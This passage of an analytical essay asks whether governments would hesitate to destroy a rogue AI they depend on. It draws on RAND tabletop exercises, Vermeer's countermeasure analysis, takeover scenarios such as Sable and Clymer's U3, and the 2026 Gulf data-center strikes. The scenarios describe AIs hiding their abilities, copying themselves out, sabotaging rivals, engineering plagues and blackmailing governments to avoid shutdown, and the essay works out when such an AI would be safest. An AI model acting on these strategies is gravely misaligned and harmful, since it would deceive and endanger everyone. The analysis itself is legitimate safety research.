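The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. A government can hardly mobilize against China while asking for its help, so survivors could lose the partner they needed most if they blamed the wrong attacker.

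This is worse than in the earlier model, where uncertainty about the culprit only reduced the expected benefit of a strike. A rogue AI that framed a rival state could gain time and also set the armed survivors against one another. They might then use up the weapons and goodwill they needed to deal with the AI.

The players did find some steps worth taking no matter who was responsible, which RAND calls "no-regret" options: strengthening cyberdefenses around critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Isolating data centers could still do harm, for example by cutting a hospital off from its records. But the players were willing to cut off suspect sites before anyone had shown that an AI was involved, so an AI that counted on confusion to protect it from bombs might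 still lose its network connections within days.

Uncertainty about further attacks had a similar effect. In every run, players wanted to know whether more attacks were coming and how bad they might be. They said that not knowing would push them toward more aggressive responses and more preventive action, even if it was disruptive. The case for hesitation depends on leaders waiting for better information when they are unsure of a second attack. The players were probably more willing to accept disruption than real officials would be, because they didn't have to live through it. Even so, the exercises don't support the idea that doubt about the AI's next move would by itself lead a government to hold back.

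### Fighting the AI, and needing AI to do it

In every run, once players knew that AI agents were responsible, they wanted to attack them but did not know how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating a single infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Smith and colleagues report that many players thought the AI might have spread so widely that an effective response was nearly impossible.

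The players' suggestion of pulse weapons is the strongest sign in the exercises that officials might accept enormous damage to their own infrastructure. But Smith and colleagues do not say how many players favored using one, or whether any group recommended it to the president. Players also asked for an analysis of the AI's motives and psychology, partly so they could try to communicate with it. If a rogue AI offered terms, some officials might be willing to listen, even while others looked for ways to destroy it.

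In two of the runs, players argued about what ordinary citizens should do. Some thought the threat was serious enough to call for something like wartime civil defense, in which people might destroy machines that could become dangerous. Others objected that vigilantes could make the damage worse and destroy systems needed to resolve the crisis. They agreed only that the government would need to give the public clear messages.

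This dispute comes closest to the survivors' dilemma, because one side argued for sparing machines on the grounds that people would need them. However, that side was objecting to destruction by unsupervised crowds, and a person could share that objection and still want the air force to bomb a data center that experts had carefully chosen. The argument also shows that governments might not fully control the decision. People who had lost their families might burn down the nearest data center whatever the cabinet decided, and it might well be one that served the local hospital and had nothing to do with the attack.

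The players also had a military reason to keep some computers running. In every run, at least some of them argued that defending against AI cyberattacks would require AI, and they wanted plans to continue AI research and development during the crisis. Some thought capturing and studying copies of the hostile model would be valuable. They noted that private AI companies have much of the expertise, so the government would probably need their help. Survivors who thought this way would try to protect their own AI developers, and might prefer to seize a hostile site intact.

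This kind of dependence protects computing in general but does little to help the attacker. If survivors need ten large data centers to run their defenses, they have a reason to spare the ten they trust most. The rogue AI benefits only if it has infiltrated those sites, or if survivors cannot tell which ones it has infiltrated. One group of players suspected that such an AI would have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so even asking operators which sites were uncompromised would require a secure channel that does not yet exist.

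### Hesitation and the exercises of 2026

RAND designed the exercises to find gaps in American preparations, which they do well, but not to measure how reluctant people would be to destroy something they need. Notetakers recorded the issues that players raised and the capabilities and plans they asked for, and RAND analysts then looked for common themes. Girven, a member of the RAND team, wrote that the exercises reveal "moments of hesitation", but the published results for Robot Insurgency do not include a count of these moments or how long players took to decide.

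A simple experiment could test hesitation by telling some groups that a shutdown would probably kill a thousand people and others that it would probably kill a million, keeping everything else the same, and recording what each group ordered and how quickly. RAND ran its exercise only four times, slightly changed the scenario and options between runs, and gave players no such figures. Its courses of action may also have prompted some of the players' ideas, since the scenario has the government considering a shutdown of digital systems.

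The players' willingness to act is probably more impressive because only 26 people had died. That is a weak reason to disconnect a country's data centers, although the AI's spread through factories and armed forces threatened much worse. Officials who had just seen billions die would have far stronger reasons to isolate suspect sites. The players' hope for backups is less applicable to such a disaster, because the United States in the exercise still had the engineers and nurses to run them.

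A more serious limit is that the AI in Robot Insurgency provides nothing that anyone wants. It infects water plants and factories that worked before it arrived, so the players would gladly remove it if they could keep the machinery. Dependence protects an AI most when the AI itself runs the water plant and nobody else remembers how. RAND's instruction to assume present-day technology largely ruled this out. Another limit is that every group played the US government. Officials of a country whose hospitals run on computers abroad might worry less about their own strikes and more about someone else's.

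RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds of these simulations, covering many kinds of crisis. Smith and colleagues planned to run Robot Insurgency again with more carefully developed options, but RAND's 2026 reports cover other scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a later report in the same series, describes ten exercises with 119 participants about an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident and causes a global pandemic. This is closer in scale to the catastrophe at issue, but the danger comes from people misusing AI. Destroying a data center would not stop a virus already spreading, and the data center would hold no hostile AI planning to release another.

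The series also includes 26 games about economic disruption, held between April 2025 and May 2026. According to Sytsma's *Infinite Potential* (2026), players in nearly every game warned that advanced AI could displace whole categories of workers far faster than safety nets could cope. The players were worried about the effects of AI that works, but the displaced workers are also the people who would have to take over if it failed.

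European officials have faced a choice somewhat closer to the survivors'. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government has publicly backed and funded the company that makes it. Acting against the company would mean admitting a failure and turning on what the officials regarded as a strategic asset. Because they had no agreed thresholds for declaring a national crisis, participants debated what they were facing during time they could have spent responding.

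This is better evidence of hesitation than anything in the American exercises, and it arose without any mass dependence on the AI. The prospect of embarrassment and of losing an investment was enough to make the government reluctant to act. Neither would matter much after a large part of humanity had died. But officials could easily lose time again working out what kind of crisis they faced, particularly if a disease of unknown origin were killing them. In the second half of the exercise, a competing open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, appeared with the same abilities and few safety constraints. The government then lost the influence over the developer that it had been reluctant to use.

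Exercises like these can also mislead. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) discusses a report by the news site Axios that AI companies now rehearse for the aftermath of a major catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the Internet or even power and water. Lawson objects that the news media treat such scenarios as evidence of the threat, and that similar scenarios have assumed for thirty years that the public will panic. The Robot Insurgency players also worried about panic in the two runs where they discussed the public. Their concern shows what officials expect of the public but is no guide to how survivors would behave.

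### What a nuclear pulse would do

Vermeer examined three countermeasures, including the pulse weapons that players suggested. According to Vox, he was concerned that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" for responding to a catastrophic AI. He assumed a worst case in which an AI is spreading around the world, threatens human well-being on a vast scale and can keep itself running without human help. He looked for measures that could affect the whole world and that the United States might take alone, at short notice.

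The fast part of the pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion lasts a tiny fraction of a second and does the most damage to electronics. Its electric field induces a voltage in any wire or metal part that acts as an antenna. The field peaks at about 50,000 volts per meter, enough to put 500 volts across a centimeter of wire and perhaps destroy the small components attached to it. Longer wires pick up more energy. A slower part of the pulse can also cause catastrophic damage to power transmission and distribution.

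Buildings weaken the fast pulse. Metal siding without windows cuts the field inside to about a tenth, so the same centimeter of wire would pick up about 50 volts. Concrete and masonry protect less, but still significantly. Many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity, which helps, though it is hard to predict how much. Vermeer concludes that nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

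The strong part of the pulse also covers a small area. To produce the peak field on the ground, a bomb has to explode less than 100 kilometers up. The pulse then affects more than a million square kilometers, but the field exceeds three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of Iceland. A more powerful bomb does little to raise the peak. The contiguous United States covers about eight million square kilometers, so covering it strongly would take around 80 explosions; Vermeer estimates 50 to 100. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The bombs could not all explode at once, because each explosion ionizes the upper atmosphere, which needs an unknown amount of time to recover before the next pulse can work properly.

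The United States has well over a thousand nuclear warheads deployed, so the number needed may not by itself rule this out. The warheads would also have to be of a suitable design, on missiles that could carry them to the right places. Hitting one country's known data centers would take far fewer. But if survivors know where the AI is, Vermeer thinks they would probably do better with a less destructive measure, such as cutting the power to a group of data centers or a region. A pulse is therefore most tempting when survivors cannot find the AI, which is also when they would need the most explosions and do the most harm to themselves.

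Vermeer's condition for using a pulse is that it must do more harm to the AI's ability to achieve its aims than to humanity's efforts to survive. This resembles the inequality in the earlier model but includes a harm that the model leaves out, since survivors also need computers, telephones and electricity to keep fighting. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, a pulse might disable the survivors' radios but leave the AI working.

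This condition is hard to meet because power lines are long and exposed, while the AI's chips sit inside buildings that may shield them quite well. A pulse might leave the chips working but bring down the grid that supplies both the AI and the people around it. The AI would lose power once its backup generators ran out of fuel, but a city without water pumps would be in trouble before then. An AI with a few weeks' fuel and some robots to fetch more could benefit from such an attack.

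Other nuclear powers might also retaliate, because a series of American nuclear explosions that disabled their infrastructure would look like a preemptive strike unless Washington had first convinced them otherwise. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be a viable way to counter a rogue AI, and his reasons seem strong against any attempt at worldwide coverage. They apply much less to conventional strikes on particular buildings, which would leave most of the grid intact and would not look like the start of a nuclear war.

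### Shutting down the Internet

Vermeer also considered a worldwide Internet shutdown, which would isolate every copy of the AI at once. It would also harm people immediately, because factories and utilities use the Internet for their control systems, and banks, emergency services, traffic control and armed forces use it too. Vermeer expects that a shutdown without preparation would cause massive economic damage and significant harm to people's well-being, depending on which functions fail and for how long. He gives no estimate of deaths.

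The benefit is much less certain. He examined three ways to do it, and a capable AI might find a way around each of them:

| Method | What it would do | How the AI might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Make the largest network companies withdraw the routes that carry traffic | Make almost the whole Internet unreachable | Set up new routes through smaller and private networks |
| Shut down the servers at the root of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses | Make most name lookups fail after about a day | Use the numerical addresses directly |
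| Disconnect major exchange points and undersea cables | Disrupt most traffic and isolate some regions | Use satellites, private cables and connections within countries |

Shutting down the domain name system looks the most feasible, because nine of its twelve root operators have their headquarters in the United States and the other three are in allied countries. But website names exist because people cannot remember long strings of numbers, and Vermeer calls the system "a solution to a human problem". A shutdown would prevent nurses from opening patients' records and could leave the AI unaffected.

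Physical disconnection would be more robust but much harder, because there are more than a thousand exchange points, where networks exchange traffic, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. But cutting off just the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. That could slow an AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to work together, which might be very valuable if the alternative were a second attack.

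But none of these methods would destroy the AI. Survivors would still have to find and remove its copies, and governments would have made that search harder to coordinate by disabling the Internet. If each copy could act alone, the loss of communication might hinder the AI less than it hindered the governments.

### Hunter programs and bombing

The third option, using other AI systems against the rogue one, partly supports the players who thought defense would need AI. Vermeer describes programs that would spread through networks and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and "hunter/killer" programs that would find and delete its copies. He considers these tools more likely to work than a pulse or an Internet shutdown, though still highly speculative. A hunter program effective enough to beat a rogue AI might need so much independence that people could lose control of it too.

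The hunters' main advantage over a rogue AI would be computing power. The rogue AI might have to steal capacity from scattered machines, while the hunters could have whole data centers to themselves. That gives survivors another reason to keep large data centers standing, provided the AI does not already control them. If it does, the AI has the advantage, and destroying those sites becomes more attractive because it would deprive the AI of computing power.

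Vermeer did not assess that kind of strike, and he based his judgment that it would be hard to carry out worldwide on what he calls an "initial, cursory" examination. He also left out more local measures, such as cutting the power to individual data centers, although he thinks these are likely to be critical parts of an overall strategy. Many governments could take such steps on their own territory at the same time, and he concludes that rapid action with partners, planned before a crisis, might work better than a single American operation. He did not estimate how many people would die if governments bombed the data centers they could find.

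## Takeover scenarios in which survivors need the AI

The AI in RAND's exercises did nothing useful for its victims, but some takeover stories describe an AI that survivors need. In a 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, describe an AI that starts a plague and then becomes the only doctor able to treat it. Such stories aren't evidence that events would go that way, but their writers have to decide what governments do after the attack and what the AI still needs from people, and readers can judge whether those decisions make sense.

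### How Sable becomes the only doctor

SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recounts the book's story of Sable, an AI trained by a company called Galvanic. Sable hides its abilities, copies itself out of the company's computers and gets hold of 2,000 GPUs through crimes such as fraud and blackmail. It also breaks back into Galvanic and replaces Sable-mini, a smaller model the company is about to release, with a version of its own design. Millions of people then start using an assistant that works for Sable.

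Within months, Sable worries mainly that somebody will build a rival. It ruins other companies' training runs, stirs up scandals among their staff and plants subtle faults in chips. It can't reach some military laboratories because their networks have no outside connection. Sable wants to weaken people's control over the world without wrecking the power stations and factories it still depends on, so it designs a disease that will let it choose whom to save.

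The disease escapes from an institute in San Francisco, and police arrest a researcher there. He says he was trying to make something beneficial and that his AI had suggested it, but the logs show the AI repeatedly warning him against it. Existing drugs are scarce and treat only part of the illness. Each patient needs a treatment designed for them, which Sable-mini can propose in an hour. Soon every GPU in the world is running Sable-mini, and within a week researchers have halved the time it needs per patient.

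After six months a tenth of humanity is dead, including a disproportionate number of AI researchers, who were at a conference in the city when the outbreak began. So many jobs are empty that nobody resists automation anymore. The illness later returns in people who had been treated, and robots take over the work of those who die. Eventually Sable learns how to redesign itself, becomes far more intelligent and no longer needs people.

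Ordinary dependence on AI may not protect the chips that a rogue AI needs, but in this scenario the disease makes people depend on those same chips. The two uses are almost impossible to separate, because every large data center is full of Sable-mini and is keeping patients alive.

Suppose seven billion people are alive, two billion of them will die without treatment, and switching off every GPU would end the danger for good. Suppose also that Sable, if guilty, will go on to kill everyone. Survivors should then switch it off only if they think it is more than 29 percent likely to be guilty. Once only 500 million people still need treatment, the threshold falls to 7 percent. Sable is therefore safest at the height of the epidemic and loses protection with every patient it cures. It matters a great deal to the plan that the illness returns, because a lasting cure would have ended the dependence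 within months.

### Keeping the secret

Sable's guilt has to stay hidden for more than two years. The arrested researcher has already told the police that an AI put him up to it, and anyone looking for a motive would notice that the outbreak has left one company's model running on every GPU in the world. *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (Clymer, 2025) also describes an engineered plague. One reader objected that an extreme disease from nowhere would make everyone suspect AI, and that an enraged public would then destroy it.

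The objection is reasonable, but the public would lose its own medicine by destroying Sable. Players in the RAND exercises were willing to isolate suspect data centers before anyone had identified the culprit, but those data centers were not designing treatments for the players' families. On the figures above, a government that thought there was a 20 percent chance Sable was the culprit would be right to keep using it.

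Investigators would also have little help, because many of the people best able to examine an AI are dead and the computers they would use are running Sable-mini. But Sable leaves little evidence partly because the scenario has it reason in long strings of numbers instead of words, which makes it unusually hard to read. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its video retelling explains that the video's makers gave their version ordinary written reasoning to bring it closer to current systems. An AI of that kind might leave a written record of its plans, though someone would have to keep the record and read it. Sable could plausibly keep its secret for a few months, but two years seems less plausible with so many copies, accomplices and laboratories involved.

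### Finding another doctor

Sable-mini only designs the treatments, which people make in their own factories. To replace it, survivors would need another source of designs but no new industry. Human specialists could not work fast enough for billions of patients, but another AI might. One candidate is the AI that Sable builds in the story to create the disease, a version of itself that is brilliant at biomedicine but otherwise so limited that it follows orders. If such an AI is possible, governments would want their own.

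The journalist Piper complains in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* that Yudkowsky and Soares barely argue for their assumption that nobody can soon build a superintelligent AI that answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals of its own. If they are wrong, survivors might have a capable medical model with no goal of ruling them.

A similar dispute concerns AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which competing companies lose control of their AIs. Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can equip buildings to keep disease out. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025), who cowrote the scenario, accepted that a friendly rival could stop any particular attack. But he expected power to be too concentrated by then, and thought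 that even a six-month lead might be decisive. Tom Davidson replied in the same discussion that six months matters less when physical equipment takes years to install. Abram Demski doubted that the equipment would work at all, since hostile AIs would design it and could secretly make it defective.

Survivors of Sable's plague would need less from a rival AI than Buterin does. The rival would only have to design treatments, not defeat Sable, and it could be slower. If it could save half of the two billion patients, the suspicion needed to justify switching Sable off would fall from 29 to 14 percent. But the rival would need chips too. As long as Sable-mini designs better treatments, every chip a government reserves for a backup means more deaths that week, and few ministers would want to defend that choice.

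Even so, the weakest part of the plan seems to be that Sable has to hold back every serious competitor in the world. The book concedes that Sable cannot reach some military laboratories. A commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defense of the book, points out that AI will keep improving until superintelligence arrives, so the world will be quite different by then. Unless Sable's abilities appear in a sudden jump, other capable systems should be close behind.

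Yudkowsky and Soares answer all such complaints by presenting Sable's methods as illustrations and only the ending as a prediction. They compare humanity to someone playing chess against a much stronger program, who can be sure of losing without knowing the moves. That may be a fair defense of their main claim, but it makes the story weaker evidence about hesitation, because an AI that can always find another way to win doesn't particularly need survivors to spare it. In *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book in Asterisk, Clara Collier insists that "details matter", and they do for this question.

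### Governments that surrender and governments that shoot

Other scenarios do not depend on a grateful public. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 podcast interview, Patel asked the researcher Carl Shulman how an AI could turn intelligence into physical power. Shulman answered that however clever the AI is, people can destroy its servers until it either has a base that works without humans or controls human society. Giant server farms are limited in number and easy to identify. He therefore expects an AI to begin in secret if it can, while people go on building and powering its computers.

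Shulman thinks that if people discovered the AI early, it might hold them off by threatening a plague. An AI able to kill most of humanity would have the bargaining power of a nuclear superpower, and governments might hesitate to bomb its servers. Patel objected that governments would surely rather lose most of their people than hand over all power. Shulman replied that they would be choosing between certain death now and a promise that might turn out to be true. This is ordinary deterrence, and it would work even on a country that used no AI. In a variant he describes, people would depend on the AI for the remedy to a slow-acting disease it had released. The AI would give the remedy only to those who surrendered, and everyone else could see that they survived.

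The AI could also play governments against one another. Shulman imagined it offering advanced technology to countries that lag behind in AI, such as North Korea or Russia, in return for server farms and robots under its control. Some of the benefits would be immediate and easy to verify, and each leader would know that another might accept if he refused. Patel hoped that no government would be stupid enough to agree, but Shulman pointed to the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Most of the soldiers who overthrew the Aztecs were local enemies of the Aztecs, and the Spanish later subjugated them as well. A country armed by the AI might also soon be too dangerous to attack, which would protect any servers on its territory.

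Clymer, who works on AI safety, describes one such takeover in a story he calls his worst nightmare rather than a prediction. His AI, U3, expects what is left of the world's armed forces to attack it after the plague, so it first tricks the United States and China into a war that uses up most of their conventional long-range missiles. It also builds hidden bases on every major continent. When a fifth of humanity is dead, and half is expected to be dead two weeks later, U3 contacts heads of state in their shelters and offers vaccines and resistant crops in exchange for surrender.

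In a hypothetical country of 100 million people, 80 million are still alive, and the government expects another 30 million to die within two weeks if it refuses to surrender. If refusing carried no further danger, surrender would save more lives on average as long as the chance that U3 would later kill everyone was below about 38 percent. Refusing is also dangerous, so a government might reasonably surrender even if that chance were much higher. In the story, Russia tests the samples, finds that they work and submits. Other governments refuse on principle or because they distrust the AI that is murdering their people. The United States and China ignore the offer, fire nuclear missiles at Russian cities and use their remaining long-range missiles on U3's suspected bases.

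In Clymer's scenario, survivors strike in the middle of a catastrophe, and their targets include the country that accepted the AI's help. They fail because many of the bases are decoys and they can no longer find experts to repair their weapons. Clymer admits that his guesses are probably "wildly off", but he reminds readers who think governments would do something cleverer that a real superintelligence would be cleverer than he is.

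In the more pessimistic ending of AI 2027, the AI never faces this problem. Late in 2027 it is advising most senior American officials, for whom losing it would be like losing a laptop and a best friend at once. It could perhaps stage a coup, but people could still probably "pull the plug", so it waits. Robots build factories and more robots until the AI no longer needs human workers and human soldiers no longer threaten it. It then kills nearly everyone within hours, and drones hunt down the few people left in bunkers and submarines, so no government survives to make any decisions.

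Kokotajlo has since said that he expects real events to be much less clean than this, and that he could imagine "something more like a messy war". He and his coauthors were trying to keep the story short and simple. In a messy war, some armed governments would still be fighting while the AI ran much of their economy, so survivors would have a real choice about whether to spare it.

### What the AI needs from people

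The three stories differ in how long the AI goes on needing human workers:

| Story | When the AI attacks | When it stops needing people |
|---|---|---|
| Sable | Within about a year of leaving the laboratory | About three years after leaving it |
| Clymer | June 2026 | 2031 |
| AI 2027 | Mid-2030 | By late 2029, before it attacks |

The research group AI Impacts argues that suddenly killing all humans would also destroy anything like current AI, because people run the power stations and replace the parts that break. GPUs last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires an extremely complicated supply chain with only a few key companies at each step. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in engineers' heads.

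The essay answers several objections. An AI might work out how to do all these jobs, but it would be relying on untested skills to survive. It could test them first, but people would notice an AI practicing chip manufacture more easily than one lying about its goals. It could coerce or persuade the experts, but they are scattered around the world and it would need all of them. An AI with no long-term goals might not care whether it survived, but it would also have less reason to seize power.

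One reader complained that the essay never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side, and so overlooks obvious partial solutions. On the forum LessWrong, where the same essay appears as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, another reader replied that an AI able to kill everybody at once would already have made itself independent of humans. Others suggested that it would keep some people alive, perhaps for generations, or bargain with them. One imagined a weaker AI that seizes computers and power lines without thinking ahead, and later requests maintenance when nobody is left to provide it. Any survivors could not bargain with such an AI, because it would not understand how much it needed them.

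An AI that understood it needed people would have selfish reasons to look after survivors, and could give them excellent medical care while caring nothing for them. Suppose a chip factory cannot run without five particular experts. If a plague kills a tenth of the population at random, all five survive 59 percent of the time. If it kills half, that falls to 3 percent. The AI would want to treat those five first. It would then have to keep their families alive to get their cooperation. It would also need to protect the farmers, drivers and nurses who support them.

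The number of people an AI would have to keep alive is uncertain. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that today's AI systems need tens of millions of human workers. Clymer's plague leaves more than that alive, about 240 million people or 3 percent of humanity, but one of his readers thought so few could never maintain the industry that U3 needs. Lee argued in the debate that it matters where the survivors are as well as how many there are. If a vital mineral comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. He also thought that restarting the world's chip factories might take decades if all their employees vanished, even with the machines and textbooks intact.

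Cotra and Lee disagreed about how long AI will depend on people. Cotra thought it more likely than not that AI could sustain itself without people within ten years. She argued that companies have a strong incentive to automate chip production and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn unfamiliar jobs by trial and error. Lee put the chance below 10 percent within twenty years, arguing that robots that work reliably and cheaply for years take far longer to develop than software. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses the word "adequacy" for the point at which machines could just barely keep an industry going without people, and notes that no major industry has reached it.

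While an AI still depends on human workers, survivors can fight it by stopping work as well as by bombing. Power station crews could shut an AI down within days, or within weeks if it had large stocks of fuel, but they would shut down hospitals too. Chip engineers could strike without harming patients, but the AI might not be affected for years. The AI could retaliate much faster by refusing to treat the workers' children. Strikes would also become less of a threat as the AI needed fewer people. Cotra pointed out that once it needs only thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough.

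Governments may not control this leverage. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that it belongs to whoever controls what the AI needs, and that everyone else's welfare then depends on how that group treats them. For example, the engineers at one power station might negotiate good terms only for their own town. The paper also predicts that human leverage will fade as AI becomes more capable, unless the losses people can inflict on an AI keep pace with what it can produce.

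An AI that needs people only temporarily has little reason to look after them properly. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that a hostile and vastly stronger AI need not mean catastrophe. It considers increasingly weak human positions, from one in which people can still credibly punish the AI to one in which the AI has no rivals and no long-term stake in humanity's future. Sable's patients are close to that last position, the bleakest of them. They are safe only until Sable learns to redesign itself, and they cannot know when that will happen.

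### Useful servant, rescuer or blackmailer

An AI can try to become indispensable before it attacks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a warning from Dan Hendrycks that especially savvy AIs will "enmesh themselves in essential functions like power grids", which would make them harder to deactivate. The AI in AI 2027 does this very successfully. The approach looks like good service and doesn't require killing anyone. But it protects the AI mainly while people think it is harmless, and they would stop thinking so if they traced a mass-casualty attack to it.

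Sable instead creates a new need through the attack itself and arrives as the rescuer. It can make people dependent within weeks, and they feel grateful to it, but its protection depends on their believing it is innocent. Suppose survivors learn the truth while two billion people are still waiting for treatment, and put the chance of a second attack that kills everyone at 60 percent. A strike on Sable that halved that chance would save 2.1 billion expected lives, slightly more than the number of patients it would condemn. Patients would also have to wonder whether the medicine was safe. If survivors believed that half of the treatments were traps, they would count only one billion of those patients as people Sable would really have saved.

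The patients would still be sick after the discovery, so some governments might still want to keep Sable working. They could isolate it, pass it medical questions and have human specialists check every answer. But they would know it was an enemy holding their sick people hostage, and Sable would have to rely on threats from then on.

An AI that blackmails survivors gives up secrecy. When U3, the AI in Clymer's scenario, offers vaccines in exchange for surrender, it reveals to every government that it started the plague, which removes any doubt that might have kept them from attacking it. It also has trouble making its promises believable. But it can demand open obedience, which an AI that hides its role and acts as a rescuer cannot, and it can divide the states that accept from those that refuse. It needs only a few to accept, provided that the others cannot destroy it. An openly hostile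 AI therefore depends less on being needed than on being hard to attack. Clymer has U3 hide its bases and empty its enemies' arsenals before it makes any government an offer.

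## What happened when data centers were lost

No country has been in the position described in the takeover stories, where patients would die within weeks without one particular AI model. Hospitals, freight companies and banks in 2026 use AI for many jobs, but they depend far more on ordinary computing, such as the database that holds a patient's allergies or the login system that lets a nurse open it. When fires, drones and faulty software have knocked out computers, most of the services people lost were of this ordinary kind. Those losses are the best available evidence on K, the number of people who would die because services stop.

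### What runs on AI and what runs on ordinary computers

The federal office for health information technology reported that 71 percent of American hospitals used predictive AI linked to their record systems in 2024, up from 66 percent a year earlier, most often to estimate which patients were likely to get worse. Without those predictions, nurses would go back to watching patients and judging for themselves, and some patients would probably die as a result. Nurses would not know what drugs anyone was taking if the records themselves were lost. Logistics and communications are similar. A trucking company may use AI to forecast demand, and a telephone company may use it to spot faults, but older kinds of software record the orders and connect the calls.

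Nobody seems to have measured how many essential services would stop without AI models. The number is also changing quickly as companies hand more work to AI, so a low figure for 2026 would be a poor guide to 2030.

Dependence on cloud computing, which means renting computers in someone else's data center, is easier to document. Amazon's cloud division says Bahrain has moved over 85 percent of its government's computing work to the cloud (AWS, 2026). *Sovereign 2.0* (2026), a paper on keeping cloud systems running in a crisis, notes that customers often concentrate critical work in a few regions, partly for speed and partly because of regulation.

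AI and ordinary services share buildings in some places but not in others. The largest AI sites are specialized. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes one in Indiana that runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts. Older data centers would have to be rebuilt to run such equipment. But Vogt and Kollars (2026) note in *Data Center Warfare* that operators are converting many conventional data centers to hold a mix of ordinary and AI chips. Serving a finished model also takes only about half the power that a training site needs.

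Cloud companies sell both kinds of service from the same regions. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that US military networks run on the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps, and that the military has used the AI model Claude on AWS. Bahrain's Information and eGovernment Authority has announced that it will add Amazon's service for running AI models to the government's own cloud. There appears to be no public count of the buildings that host both kinds of service. A rogue AI could be easy to separate from other services if it were confined to a giant campus in Indiana, but hard to separate if it rented capacity alongside a ministry.

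Separate buildings may share a power supply. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* points out that telecommunications, finance, health care and transport all rely heavily on electricity, and that three grids supply the continental United States. Survivors who cut the power to a region would disrupt all of these services at once, while a missile that destroyed one building might leave most of them running.

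### Iran's strikes on data centers in the Gulf

In March 2026 Iran carried out what were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any war. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran in February, and Iran retaliated across the Gulf with missiles and drones. On 1 March drones directly hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, lost power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting (Fortune 2026).

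According to Kahn, Iran's Fars news agency said that Iran had attacked the Bahrain site to identify how such data centers supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. AWS declined to comment, and it is not publicly known whether any military computing stopped.

AWS divides each region into "availability zones", which are separate data centers that back one another up. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that this protects customers against a fire or power cut in one zone. The strikes disabled two of the UAE's three zones at once and impaired one in Bahrain, so the remaining buildings could not take over the work. Storage and database services failed, along with the apps built on them.

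Customers noticed the outages mainly in banking, payments and deliveries. Christian lists Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank, the payment platforms Hubpay and Alaan, and Careem, a popular app for rides and food. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's phone app was down for 48 hours, but most of its customers could still get at their money. Khan (2026), in *ADCB restores digital banking services after 48-hour disruption*, reports that the bank's branches, cash machines and website kept working, and that the bank did not say what had caused the failure.

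Many companies recovered within days by moving to data centers elsewhere. *AWS signals its Mideast services aren’t coming back online soon*, from the business news outlet EnterpriseAM, reports that the delivery firm Talabat, Careem and others were soon running again as affected services moved to AWS sites in Europe, the United States and Asia. EnterpriseAM moved its own website and filled the gaps by hand from local copies. Customers still could not reach data they had stored in the Gulf before the strikes.

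Banks, health care providers and government agencies in the Gulf often have to keep their data inside the country by law, and Christian points out that this left them waiting for damaged data centers to return to service. The UAE's central bank quickly relaxed its rules, and by 10 March it had given banks temporary permission to move some data to foreign data centers, though no other Gulf state had done the same, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026). Companies redirecting their traffic preferred India and Singapore, according to Startmag's *The Emirates shift data traffic abroad after the attack on AWS facilities*.

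*Sovereign 2.0* treats the loss of data centers as a problem of authority as well as technology, because someone must have the authority to reroute traffic, relax the rules and call in emergency suppliers. A mass-casualty attack would kill some of the people with that authority, and their deputies might not know the passwords.

The buildings took far longer to recover than the services did. Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) reported another disruption in Bahrain on 24 March. A later attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai. Two months after the first strikes, AWS expected repairs in the UAE to take several more months and had stopped billing customers there, according to heise online's *After drone attack*. When fighting resumed in July, Iran said its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain. TechSpot's *Iran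 claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent confirmation, and AWS's Bahrain region was already offline.

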